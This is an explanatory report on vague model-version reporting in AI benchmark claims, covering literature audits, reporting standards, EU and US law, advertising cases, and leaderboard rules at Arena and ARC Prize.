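Papers often omitted settings too. Of 524 papers on models with a reasoning mode, 21.2% stated whether it was on. In a larger group of 1,044 papers, 2.2% of abstracts stated this. Of papers on models that can use tools, 5.6% reported whether the model had access to them. About 72% of papers described their prompting strategy, but only 1.2% reported every setting that applied to the model they tested. That rate has risen from 0.6% for papers published in 2023 to 3.0% for those published in 2026.

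The audit gives no figure for how many papers name an exact snapshot. For comparison, Gringras and Salahshoor cite a study by Ko and colleagues (2025), which found that 96.9% of 159 medical papers in leading journals gave the model version and 50.9% gave the date of the queries. Reporting is probably worse in average journals.

Vague naming is clearest in papers that appeared to test very old models. The audit recorded GPT-3.5 or an older model as the best one tested in 995 papers from 2025 and 2026. Only 207 of them named GPT-3.5 or GPT-3. Most of the rest gave only the name "ChatGPT", which the audit's software treated as the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo. By 2025 that name could have referred to any of several much better models, so it isn't enough to identify which one was tested.

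### How far behind were the models tested?

The audit's main result is that academic papers usually test models weaker than the best available at the time. To measure the difference, Gringras and Salahshoor used the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one number. The scale is fixed so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. For each paper they calculated:

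*gap = ECI of the best model publicly available on the test date − ECI of the best model the paper tested*

Across 12,668 papers, the median gap between the model tested and the best model was 10.45 points, about 1.3 times the 7.9-point difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The gap grew by about four points with each year of publication.

However, the calculation needs a test date, and most papers don't give one. Gringras and Salahshoor assumed that those authors ran their tests 180 days before publication, or on the model's release date if that was later. The result depends heavily on this assumption:

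| Test date used | Median gap, in ECI points |
|---|---|
| Publication date, where the paper gives no test date | 14.84 |
| 180 days before publication, where the paper gives no test date | 10.45 |
| 365 days before publication, where the paper gives no test date | 3.83 |
| Only the 746 papers with a stated date and a scored model | 3.52 |

The last row requires no guesses about dates, but it may not hold for the whole literature, since authors who report dates may also choose newer models. The treatment of "ChatGPT" matters less. When Gringras and Salahshoor matched the bare name to the model it probably meant at the time, the median fell from 10.45 to 9.01. The gap is positive under all these assumptions, which is strong evidence that papers lag, but the size of the lag is uncertain, largely because so many authors left out the date.

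A paper can be accurate about an old model, but problems arise when readers apply its result to AI in general. Abstracts often encourage this. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of abstracts draw conclusions about AI or language models as a class instead of the models tested.

### How reliable is the automated coding?

DeepSeek's V4 Flash, an AI model, read the papers for the audit because people could not have coded so many within the budget. Gringras and Salahshoor checked its work by coding a sample themselves. They agreed on the main model tested for only 72% of the 177 papers that both of them included. Their agreement after correcting for chance was 0.68, below the minimum of 0.80 they had set in advance.

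Their protocol required them to stop at that point, revise the coding scheme and check it again. They changed the rule so that software always picks the highest-scoring model a paper tested, but they did not pause the work or repeat the two-person check. Some of the disagreement was probably about which of several models counted as the main one, which is less worrying than misreading a model's name. It still adds uncertainty to the ECI gap, which depends on that choice.

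The figures for evaluation dates and reasoning mode (18.4% and 21.2%) have a different weakness. They depend on DeepSeek's reading of the full texts, because neither item was among the six that Gringras and Salahshoor coded by hand. They had told DeepSeek to ignore dates of submission, publication and model release, which reduces the risk of false positives, but DeepSeek could have missed some genuine test dates.

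Full texts were also available for only about a quarter of the papers. Medical papers made up half of the papers with full texts but 28% of the rest, and medical authors report dates unusually often, so the true rate across all the papers may be below 18.4%. Errors in reading the papers would have to be very large for most of them to actually report the date.

### What is missing from benchmark records?

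A third study, *EVALUATION CARDS* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026), presents a public tool that combines about 102,000 results for 5,816 models from papers, leaderboards and developers in one searchable format. When the results were grouped by model, benchmark and scoring method, 96.5% of these combinations lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, and 93.9% lacked the temperature.

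Reuel and colleagues compared 180 cases where a developer and an independent group had both reported results for the same model on the same benchmark. The developers' records contained none of the basic settings, while the independent groups' records contained 16.6% of them on average. Some developers may have published the settings in a document that the tool did not read, so these figures are best read as showing what a reader can find alongside the score.

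They also contain little information about versions, because the list of basic settings doesn't include the snapshot. To combine records, the tool has to match different names for the same model. Reuel and colleagues give the example of `gpt-4`, `gpt-4-0613` and "OpenAI GPT-4". Matching these names makes scores easier to find, but it can hide whether a source identified the version, since only `gpt-4-0613` specifies a dated snapshot.

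### What do the voluntary standards require?

Three recent reporting standards would each close some of these gaps. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, by McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), is for developers' reports on chemical and biological risks. VERSIO-AI, a 13-item checklist by Gringras and Salahshoor, is for academic papers that test existing models. Reuel and colleagues drew up a much longer list for evaluations of any kind and are still seeking expert review of it.

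| Information about the tested model | VERSIO-AI | Evaluation Cards, draft items | STREAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | Provider's exact identifier | Model version in the run logs | Which versions the developer tested |
| Match with the released model | No item | Yes | Yes |
| Unreported tests of earlier versions | No item | Yes | No item |
| Test date | Yes | Timeline of runs and release | Only in the sample answer |
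| Safeguards during the test | No item | Changes made during the test | Yes |
| Reasoning mode | Yes | Settings used in each run | Part of a general description of the method |

STREAM is the most precise about released models. A developer must state "whether any instances were identical to the version ultimately deployed", and whether each tested version had all, some or few of its final safeguards. If the developer tested only other versions, full credit also requires an estimate, which can be a short description, of how their abilities differ from those of the released model.

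McCaslin and colleagues include a sample answer about a fictional model, Apex 2.7. It lists a near-final version without safeguards and a final version with them, gives the date and time of each, and confirms that the final version is identical to the public release. If OpenAI and Meta had published similar notes, readers would have known immediately that the tested versions of o3 and Maverick were not the released ones. STREAM wouldn't have required these notes because it covers only chemical and biological benchmarks, but McCaslin and colleagues say it would be fairly simple to extend.

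Reuel and colleagues' draft contains an equally direct question: "Were reported results generated on model versions different from the released model?" They also ask whether the evaluator tested earlier versions and left out the results. The second question is useful because a developer could test five checkpoints and publish only the best score. Even if the developer correctly named that checkpoint, readers who didn't know about the other four would get too favourable a picture. Compliance is a weak point because evaluators don't have to fill in every field. The tool shows what is missing but doesn't set a pass mark.

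Gringras and Salahshoor want journals to reject papers without review if they fail any of three core items in VERSIO-AI:

- **Item 1:** "Model version, to the exact identifier the provider exposes".
- **Item 5:** "Declared capability frame", meaning whether the paper's claims concern the best models available, models in ordinary use or one particular tier. The model tested has to fit the claim, so a test of a small, cheap model can't support a conclusion about the best ones.
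- **Item 7:** "Reasoning mode status, where applicable".

Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that authors could cover all three in only about two sentences. The separate VERSIO-AI specification has a different rule for rejection, based on Item 1 and Item 3 (the test date). Gringras and Salahshoor acknowledge that they have not reconciled the two rules.

The specification's rule is better for identifying the version. An author who wrote `deepseek-chat` would satisfy Item 1 whichever of the ten releases under that name had answered, but the date would often narrow them down to one. Neither rule covers fallback, so a tester could satisfy Item 1 by writing `claude-fable-5` without mentioning that Claude Opus 4.8 had answered some of the questions.

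Access is the least developed part of all three standards. VERSIO-AI has an item for "Provider and access method", which would distinguish a test through an API from one in a chatbot, and STREAM partly covers access with its questions about the released version and its safeguards. None of the three clearly requires an evaluator to say who can use the tested configuration and on what terms. Even if OpenAI had named the snapshot and reasoning level behind GPT-5.6 Sol's 11.5% on ExploitBench, readers would still have had to find out for themselves that the level was not on sale.

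## What does the law require developers to say about the tested version?

Developers can ignore the reporting standards that researchers have proposed, but they must follow the law, which covers disclosure of the tested version unevenly. The European Union makes developers keep detailed records about their models, mainly for regulators. Laws in California, New York and Illinois cover the most powerful models and focus on catastrophic risk. Older laws against misleading advertising are the most likely to cover an ordinary benchmark score, because they apply to claims about any product, but there are few precedents for using them on AI model versions.

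### The records that EU law requires

The EU's AI Act has special rules for general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task and which other companies can build into their products. *Article 53*, as currently published by the European Commission, requires the provider to keep technical documentation covering how it trained and tested the model and "the results of its evaluation". National authorities and the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, can ask to see this documentation. The provider must also give information to downstream providers, the companies that build AI systems on the model. It has to publish only a summary of the training data.

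A developer therefore has to record its test results, but Article 53 doesn't require it to publish them or to explain any it does publish.

Annex XI lists the minimum contents of the file for the authorities, and Annex XII lists what downstream providers must receive. Both require the release date, but neither requires an identifier for the model version. Annex XII does require "the versions of relevant software" needed to use the model, but that could tell a customer which version of a software library to install without identifying which snapshot of the model it will reach.

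Annex XI also requires a detailed description of evaluation methods and results for models with "systemic risk", meaning those powerful enough to cause harm on a very large scale. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

Many large developers show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models, Transparency Chapter* contains a form for the documentation, which the Commission also offers separately as the European Commission's *Model Documentation Form*. Four entries bear on the version:

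| Entry | What the developer fills in | Who it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Model name | A unique identifier and the names of the publicly available versions | AI Office, national authorities, downstream providers |
| Model authenticity | Evidence of where the model comes from, "where available" | AI Office, national authorities |
| Release date | The date of first release through any channel | AI Office, national authorities, downstream providers |
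| Distribution channels | The ways to obtain the model | All three, but only the authorities learn the level of access |

The first entry is "The unique identifier for the model (e.g. Llama 3.1-405B)". Meta released Llama 3.1-405B both as a base model and as a version trained to follow instructions, so the form's example doesn't identify one set of weights. The list of public versions could provide that detail if the developer names every snapshot, but it wouldn't include a version that the developer tested and never released, such as o3-preview.

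The developer supplies "Evidence that establishes the provenance and authenticity of the model". The form gives two examples, "a secure hash if binaries are distributed" and "the URL endpoint in the case of a service". A hash identifies the exact file, but a URL identifies only where customers send their requests, and DeepSeek has often changed the model behind an unchanged name. The evidence is therefore weaker for commercial services, where outsiders need it most because they can't inspect the weights.

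Downstream providers are not among the recipients of this entry, even though they could use a hash to check a downloaded copy. Article 53 also exempts models under a free and open-source licence from this documentation, unless they pose systemic risk. That exemption matters little to readers, because anyone can download such a model and compute the hash.

The form has no entry for evaluation results. A regulator with the completed form would know which versions a developer sold, but would need other documents to connect any of them to a score.

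Developers must give downstream providers the information meant for them without waiting for a request. Authorities must request information, state their legal basis and purpose, and ask only for what they strictly need. Everyone who receives the information must keep it confidential. The Code only encourages developers to consider publishing some of it.

A researcher who wants to check a score has no right to any of this, because they are not a downstream provider. A company that builds products on the model can ask for further information it needs to understand the model's capabilities and limitations, and a developer that has signed the Code must normally answer within 14 days. For example, a company that chose the model for its coding score could reasonably ask which snapshot and settings produced that score, although the developer could refuse to reveal trade secrets.

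### When is a new version a new model?

A developer that has signed the Code must update the documentation when it changes a model and keep earlier editions until ten years after the model first went on the market. An investigator could use the earlier editions to work out which versions of the model were on sale when a disputed test was run.

But the European Commission defines a model very broadly. Its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) say that a model's life begins with its large pre-training run, the main round of training that gives it general abilities. Everything the same company does to it afterwards, before and after release, counts as further development of the same model. The Commission chose this definition because developers compress, merge and retrain models so often that regulators would struggle to decide where one model ends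 and the next begins.

Under this definition, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are one model. So are the two versions of Llama 4 Maverick, if Meta made both from the same pre-training run. A developer could test one version, sell another, and truthfully tell the AI Office that it had tested "the model".

The broad definition usefully keeps a developer's duties in force through every update, as it was written to do, but it is a poor guide for readers of a benchmark table. The guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

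### Safety reports to the AI Office

The part of the Code for models with systemic risk treats versions much more carefully. The glossary of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models, Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) distinguishes versions of a model by their fine-tuning, tools and safeguards, so a version includes much of the configuration as well as the weights.

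A developer that has signed this chapter must send the AI Office a Model Report by the time it puts a model on the market. The report has to include:

- a description of the versions on the market, about to reach it or in use, with the differences in their safeguards and risks;
- all evaluation results that matter for understanding the systemic risks, with an account of how the developer ran and scored the tests;
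- a comparison of the scores across model versions and across evaluation settings;
- at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation;
- the system prompt.

"In use" covers the developer's own use, so the report may have to describe versions that customers can't access. A developer can hardly compare scores across versions without stating which version got each score. This is the closest the EU rules come to requiring a chain of custody. But they don't include the STREAM reporting standard's direct question of whether any tested version was identical to the released one.

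The duty is also limited to evaluations that help explain large-scale risks. OpenAI's results on the cyberattack test ExploitBench would very likely qualify. A rating on a chat leaderboard probably wouldn't, unless the developer used it as evidence about risk.

General benchmarks matter more when a developer claims that a new model is "similarly safe or safer" than an older one, which excuses the developer from some duties. The new model's scores on relevant lightweight benchmarks must then be no higher than the older model's, apart from negligible or harmless differences. The glossary defines "model" as a single version for such comparisons, so a developer can't use the lowest scores from several versions.

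A signatory must revise its report on a model if it has reason to believe that its case for the model's safety no longer holds. Changes that could undermine that case include further training, new tools and more computing at answer time, according to the chapter. If the signatory makes such a change on purpose, it must finish the revision before customers receive the changed model. It must also update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions.

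As a result, the AI Office may know about an update that the developer never announced to customers. But if an update raises a coding score without affecting the safety case, the developer may not have to revise the report when it makes the change.

The public gets much less information than the AI Office. Developers must publish a summary of the Model Report only if this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they can remove sensitive commercial information. The summary must describe the risk assessment results and safeguards in general terms, but it doesn't have to name the version tested.

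Independent evaluators get more access than ordinary readers. Signatories must give an adequate number of them free access to the most capable version on the market and to the matching version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model qualifies as similarly safe. Signatories also promise not to retaliate against evaluators who publish their findings and follow certain safety rules. This weakens the effect of the restrictive terms of service that Abraham and Bucknall found, but only for evaluators the developer has accepted.

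### What the AI Office can do since August 2026

The AI Office gained the power to enforce these rules on August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, run its own evaluations, order corrective steps and issue fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Under the Commission's guidelines, corrective steps can include recalling a model, and fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) says companies have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2, 2025 comply. That deadline applies to OpenAI's o3.

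The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information within a month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to August 24, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to August 29. Mätzler's date may be more reliable because he represents providers and has direct experience of the process.

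One set of requests concerned safety, security, independent external evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. Questions about external evaluations could easily extend to which version was tested, but Mondaq does not list public benchmark claims among the subjects covered.

A developer can be fined for giving the AI Office incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to such a request, but the Act's chapter on general-purpose models contains no equivalent penalty for a misleading table on a launch page.

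The complaint channels have a similar limit. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) explains that the public complaints tool excludes the duties in Articles 53 to 55, which cover model documentation and evaluation. Downstream providers have a separate channel for suspected breaches of those articles. Engineers and contractors can use an anonymous whistleblower tool. It may be the most useful of the three for identifying the tested version, because an engineer who ran the test knows which checkpoint produced the score.

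Some developers have not accepted the Code's more detailed commitments. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed it, X signed only the safety chapter, and Meta signed none of it, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). Meta must still obey the Act and show by other means that it does. The Commission has warned companies in this position to expect more requests for information.

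### State laws in the United States

California's law, *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The governor signed it in December 2025 and signed amendments in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendments brought it much closer to California's law.

Both laws apply to companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, ten times the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), New York does not count a company as a frontier developer if it only hosts or builds on other companies' models. A hosting company that serves a compressed copy of someone else's model therefore does not have to file a report, even though compression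 can change the model's scores.

New York and California require a developer to publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of one. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) lists the release date, supported languages, output modalities (such as text or images) and intended uses among the report's contents. Neither state requires a snapshot identifier or a hash.

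In California, large developers, which ZwillGen defines as those with annual revenue above $500 million, must also disclose the results of their catastrophic risk assessments and any involvement of outside evaluators. They can do this in a system card, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). A company that already publishes system cards can therefore comply without fixing the vague version names that Abraham and Bucknall found in them.

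The statutes set no numerical threshold for a substantial modification. New York requires large developers to explain in their published safety frameworks how they decide when a change is big enough to need a new report (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act*), and California has the same rule. Readers can compare a developer's conduct with its own definition, but a developer that sets a high threshold can change a model many times without publishing a new report.

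Developers don't have to publish a transparency report on versions that stay inside the company. California's definition of deployment also excludes access that a developer gives mainly for evaluation. If the law had been in force in December 2024, OpenAI could have let ARC Prize test o3-preview and announced the score without publishing a report on that version.

California prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and about a large developer's compliance with its own framework, except for statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. Large developers face penalties of up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can bring a case. New York's penalties also reach $1 million for a first violation.

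**Ordinary benchmark claims.** Most benchmark claims, such as an inflated FrontierMath score, fall outside these laws because they are not statements about "catastrophic" risk. According to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a single incident would have to kill or seriously injure over 50 people or destroy property worth over $1 billion to reach that threshold.

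An understated score could be misleading about catastrophic risk. For example, a developer might report that a model solved 5% of the tasks on a test of cyberattack skills and conclude that it poses little risk. If the developer ran the test only with safeguards on, and knew that the same weights solved 60% without them, the report could well be misleading. These laws are therefore better suited to catching a developer that hides a dangerous ability than one that exaggerates a useful one to win customers.

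Starting in 2028, Illinois's SB 315 requires large frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year. An auditor with access to internal test logs could find out which checkpoint produced a safety result, which a reader of the public report can't do. Whether auditors do so will depend on how much of the testing the audits cover.

### The US test for deceptive claims

Advertising law applies to a maths or coding score without any link to catastrophe. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a general ban on deceptive practices in commerce. Its 1983 policy statement on deception sets out a test with three parts:

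1. The company makes a claim, leaves something out or does something that is likely to mislead consumers.
2. The FTC judges this from the position of a consumer who acts reasonably in the circumstances. If the company is addressing a particular group, the FTC considers how a reasonable member of that group would understand the message.
3. The claim or omission is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what people choose to buy or use.

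The FTC doesn't have to prove that a company intended to mislead anyone. It requires a company to have a reasonable basis for an objective claim before publishing it. If an advertisement refers to a particular level of proof, such as a test result, the company must have at least that much proof. A benchmark score is a claim of this kind, so a developer can't publish a score for the released model before running the test on it.

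In *FTC v. Colgate-Palmolive* (1965), the Supreme Court considered a product test that used a substitute material. Television commercials for the shaving cream Rapid Shave appeared to show a razor shaving sandpaper moments after someone applied the cream. The "sandpaper" was plexiglass covered with loose sand. Rapid Shave could soften real sandpaper enough to shave it, but only after about 80 minutes of soaking.

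The Court upheld the FTC's finding that the undisclosed mock-up was deceptive because viewers wrongly believed they were seeing proof. Its reasoning did not depend on whether the product could do what the advertisement claimed. The Court still allowed some studio substitutes. For example, an advertiser could use mashed potato in place of ice cream in a scene, so long as it didn't present the potato as proof of the ice cream's quality.

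This reasoning applies quite well to AI benchmarks. A developer might argue that the released model would have scored just as highly as the variant it tested. Under *Colgate-Palmolive* that would not be a complete defence, because the developer presented the score as the result of a test on the released model. The comparison is weaker if the developer disclosed the substitution, since Colgate-Palmolive did not tell viewers about its own.

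In 2025 the FTC acted against Workado, which advertised its AI Content Detector as 98% accurate at telling whether a person or an AI had written a text. According to the FTC's complaint, independent tests on general-purpose text found it was 53% accurate. Workado had promoted the detector for many kinds of writing, but the model behind it was effective only on academic text.

Workado settled, and the FTC's final order of August 2025 bars it from making claims about the effectiveness of such products without competent and reliable evidence. The FTC objected to the type of text involved and did not accuse Workado of testing a different model. The case still shows that the FTC will treat an AI accuracy figure as an ordinary product claim and check whether the evidence matches what customers buy. As a settlement, it is weaker authority than a court ruling.

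### European rules on misleading and comparative advertising

The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, a consumer protection law, is unusually relevant to the problem of tested versions. A trader may not mislead the average consumer about a product's main characteristics, which include "the results and material features of tests or checks carried out on the product". Even a factually correct statement can break the rule if its overall presentation is likely to deceive people and change a decision about the product.

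The directive also covers omissions, including when a trader provides material information unclearly or ambiguously. Authorities and courts can require the trader to produce evidence for its factual claims, so a developer might have to show which version it tested.

Many customers for AI models are businesses, which this directive doesn't protect, but a separate directive on misleading and comparative advertising does. It allows a company to compare its product with a competitor's in advertising only if the comparison objectively covers "material, relevant, verifiable and representative features". In a 2006 case between the supermarket chains Lidl and Colruyt, the Court of Justice held that an advertiser who does not list the details of a comparison must tell people where and how they can readily examine those details.

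Launch tables that compare one developer's model with another's look very much like comparative advertising. In its Astra table, for example, OpenAI put a Mythos score in the "Claude Fable 5.1" column and explained this only in a footnote. OpenAI could argue that the footnote made the comparison verifiable and that Mythos was stronger than Fable on that test. A critic could reply that a heading should name the product in the column, and that most Fable customers can't use Mythos. OpenAI's argument seems better on fairness to Anthropic, because using Mythos if anything raised Anthropic's score. It is a weaker answer to a customer who wanted to know what Fable could do.

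### The Samsung Galaxy S4 case

Phone makers faced a similar dispute in 2013, when the technology site AnandTech reported that a version of Samsung's Galaxy S4 ran its graphics chip at 532 megahertz in certain benchmark apps but at no more than 480 in other software. Samsung denied intending to exaggerate the results.

Buyers in California brought a class action, *Norcia v. Samsung*, alleging that Samsung had programmed the phone to perform better when it detected a benchmark. They also complained about the phone's storage capacity. Samsung tried to move the dispute to private arbitration under a clause in a brochure inside the box, but a federal appeals court rejected that attempt in 2017. Samsung settled in 2019 with a $2.8 million fund for buyers.

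No court decided whether the benchmark behaviour was deceptive, so AI developers can learn little from the case about what counts as legally deceptive. They can learn more about remedies. Buyers waited six years for a small payment, and by then the phone was long out of date. AI companies replace their models much faster than phone makers replace phones.

The Samsung case also differs from that of Llama 4 Maverick. Samsung's customers had the same device that the reviewers tested, and the fault lay in a configuration that the phone applied only to benchmarks. An AI provider could do something similar by recognising benchmark questions and using more computing power to answer them, without changing the snapshot's name.

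### Applying the test to an unreleased variant

Suppose a developer launches a model with a high leaderboard rating beside its name and discloses in small print at the bottom of the page that an "experimental version" earned the rating. The developer releases a different version the same day. Meta's announcement of Maverick was similar, except that Meta put the word "experimental" next to the rating.

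The FTC would argue that by putting a rating under a product's name, on a page that invites people to use the product, the developer implied that the product earned it. The developer's best reply is that readers must take the page as a whole, including the note that correctly identified an experimental version. It might add that benchmark results are scientific speech, which US courts protect more strongly than advertising. That argument could help defend a research paper, but it is much less convincing for a launch page, whose purpose is to attract customers.

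The developer has a fair argument that a reasonable reader wouldn't be misled, because its audience consists largely of software engineers, many of whom know that companies test several variants and that footnotes matter. The FTC could answer that even an expert would learn from "experimental" only that the version is new or unfinished, not that it is missing from the download page. The FTC has also long held that fine print may not be enough to correct a misleading headline. If the developer promotes the same rating to the general public in a chatbot app, its argument about expert readers largely fails.

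**Is the difference material?** The developer could argue that it isn't, because customers can try a model cheaply on their own work and few would choose one for its leaderboard rating alone. But the developer featured the rating because it expected people to care about it. The FTC generally presumes that express claims are material, and claims about performance usually are. The FTC's case would be much easier if the tested version ranked second and the released version 32nd, as happened with Maverick on LMArena, than if they were one or two places apart and within the margin of error.

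A test of the experimental version is good evidence about that version, but before making a claim about the released one, the developer would need to have tested it too, or have sound reasons to expect the same result. It might argue that the two versions shared nearly all their training, but that argument would fail if, before launch, its own records showed a lower score for the released model.

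The FTC would have the stronger case on these facts, mainly because the note omits a fact customers need, that the tested version is not available to them. Different wording could easily change the result. If the label beside the rating read "experimental version, not available to customers", few reasonable readers would be misled, and the developer could still publish its best score.

The FTC would also find it harder to challenge a score from a released snapshot at its highest reasoning effort, because customers can buy that setting. It would have to show that readers took the score to describe the default setting, and that the difference was large enough to affect their choice.

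## What do benchmark organisations require before they publish a score?

Organisations that run leaderboards can refuse to list a score or remove it, whereas courts and regulators usually examine a score only after people have relied on it. A few AI benchmark organisations now set conditions about the version tested. Computer hardware benchmark organisations have more detailed rules for products that aren't yet on sale.

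### Arena's rules after Llama 4

LMArena, now called Arena, had a policy on unreleased models a year before the dispute over Llama 4 Maverick. LMSYS, the research group that started the site, considered a model unreleased if the public could not download its weights or use it through an API or service (LMSYS, 2024). A developer could enter such a model under an anonymous label and receive the result privately.

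In its April 2025 statement on Llama 4, which Willison reproduces, LMArena said that Meta's interpretation of this policy was not what it expected from developers, and promised to tighten the rules. The current version, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, dates from April 2026. Arena lists a model only if people can download its weights, call it through an API with published prices and documentation, or use it in a widely accessible service such as ChatGPT. It makes one exception, for models that appear on Arena slightly before their general release:

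- Arena's visitors must be able to chat with the model directly.
- The developer must publicly commit to releasing it within two weeks of the score.
- The developer must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it intends to release.
- Arena must have access to the model for at least 30 days.

If the developer misses the two-week deadline or the released model differs from the one tested, Arena removes the entry until it can test the public version.

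Meta could not have truthfully signed that confirmation for the experimental Maverick, so it would have had to release that version to the public or go without the rating. But Arena doesn't explain how it would detect a false confirmation. It could run the published weights of a downloadable model itself, but for a model available only through an API it would depend mostly on the developer's word.

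The rules also cover a model's weights better than its settings. Arena lets developers choose the system prompt used to test a public model, and doesn't require them to use the same prompt in their own products.

### Testing many versions and publishing one

Developers can still test unreleased models anonymously on Arena. Arena collects at least 1,000 votes on each one, unless the developer withdraws it earlier, then sends the developer the result and takes the model down. A developer can enter several variants this way and release the one voters liked best.

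In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) identified 27 private variants from Meta, 10 from Google, 7 from Amazon, 2 from OpenAI and none from academic labs in a sample of about 5,800 comparisons on the site between January and March 2025. All 27 of Meta's appeared in March, just before it released Llama 4. Another 16 on the site's separate leaderboard for image tasks brought Meta's total to 43.

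Choosing the best of several variants raises a rating in two ways. Voters may really prefer one variant to the others. Each rating also has some random error, because it rests on a limited number of votes, and the top variant is likely to be one whose error was in its favour. If *r₁* to *rₙ* are the measured ratings of *n* variants, the developer publishes

*published rating = max(r₁, r₂, …, rₙ)*

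On average this is higher than the rating of a variant picked at random.

The size of the gain depends on how much the ratings vary. If they follow a bell curve, the best of 10 will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 20 about 1.9. Singh and colleagues ran a simulation but report its result inconsistently. One passage gives a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants, and another gives about 50 points from 20. The first figure implies a standard deviation of around 65 points and the second around 27, so they can't both come from the same simulation.

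LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the researchers chose the spread arbitrarily. LMArena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, falling to zero as new votes came in. The objection is sound, and the simulation is poor evidence of how much any real developer gained. However, new votes remove only the part of the gain that comes from luck. If voters really prefer one variant's style, its advantage remains. LMArena considers that a benefit because it helps developers find their best model.

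In an experiment on LMArena, Singh and colleagues also entered two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B without telling the site that they were the same. The copies scored 1069 and 1052, and four other models ranked between them. Two different candidate versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models in between.

LMArena replied that the margins of error for the identical copies overlapped. This is true, since each margin was roughly 20 points either way, and chance would produce the gap between their scores. But a developer allowed to keep the higher score would still have gained four places without improving the model.

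The two sides also disagreed about fairness. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes with the companies they criticised. The researchers argued that LMArena had told only some developers that they could test many variants. LMArena answered that any developer with the capacity could do so, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, more than for OpenAI or xAI. It also said it had always published results only for publicly available models, which is hard to reconcile with the experimental Maverick's second place on the leaderboard.

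Singh and colleagues wanted LMArena to publish every private score permanently and to set a public limit on how many variants a developer can test, for example three at a time. LMArena has done neither. It originally planned to mark scores as provisional only when a developer had tested more than ten models at once. Now, any model that developers tested anonymously has a "preliminary" score until enough people have voted on it after release. This makes a settled rating more likely to describe the released model, but readers still can't see how many other versions the developer tried.

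### ARC Prize's two scores for GPT-6 Astra

ARC Prize runs its own tests on puzzles it keeps hidden and calls only those scores "verified". For each model, it publishes a configuration file with the model's name, reasoning levels and limits on answer length. ARC Prize discloses the gifts it receives from AI companies and says that these donors can't delay a result. It publishes results no later than 30 days after a model's public release.

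ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 with two harnesses. The standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface and lets it keep notes as it plays. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that the model's developer designed. For Astra, these preserve its hidden reasoning between requests and condense long conversations. OpenAI had argued for both settings in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), after GPT-5.6 Sol did badly with the official harness.

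ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the score and cost of every run:

| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, standard harness (nearest $1,000) | Cost, Provider Adapter (nearest $1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
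| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

The harness affected Astra's score far more than the reasoning effort did. Astra scored 34 points higher in the adapter with effort set to "none" than in the standard harness at maximum effort, and the run cost less. ARC Prize's policy is to base each score on a single run, so the small differences within the adapter column may be due to chance. The policy also caps the cost of a run at $10,000, which every Astra run exceeded.

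ARC Prize has promised to report both standard and adapter scores in future, and to label them. Standard scores allow models to be compared under equal conditions, while adapter scores indicate what a developer's own tools can add. Customers can use those tools too, because the adapter relies on documented features of OpenAI's API.

People sometimes drop the labels when they quote the scores. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. TNW had made the same mistake in its launch coverage. The fair comparison is Astra's 62.7% with Sol's 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement. A draft that OpenAI sent to journalists before launch gave Astra 98.6%, which matches the adapter score at maximum effort, so OpenAI may have switched to the best-scoring effort level.

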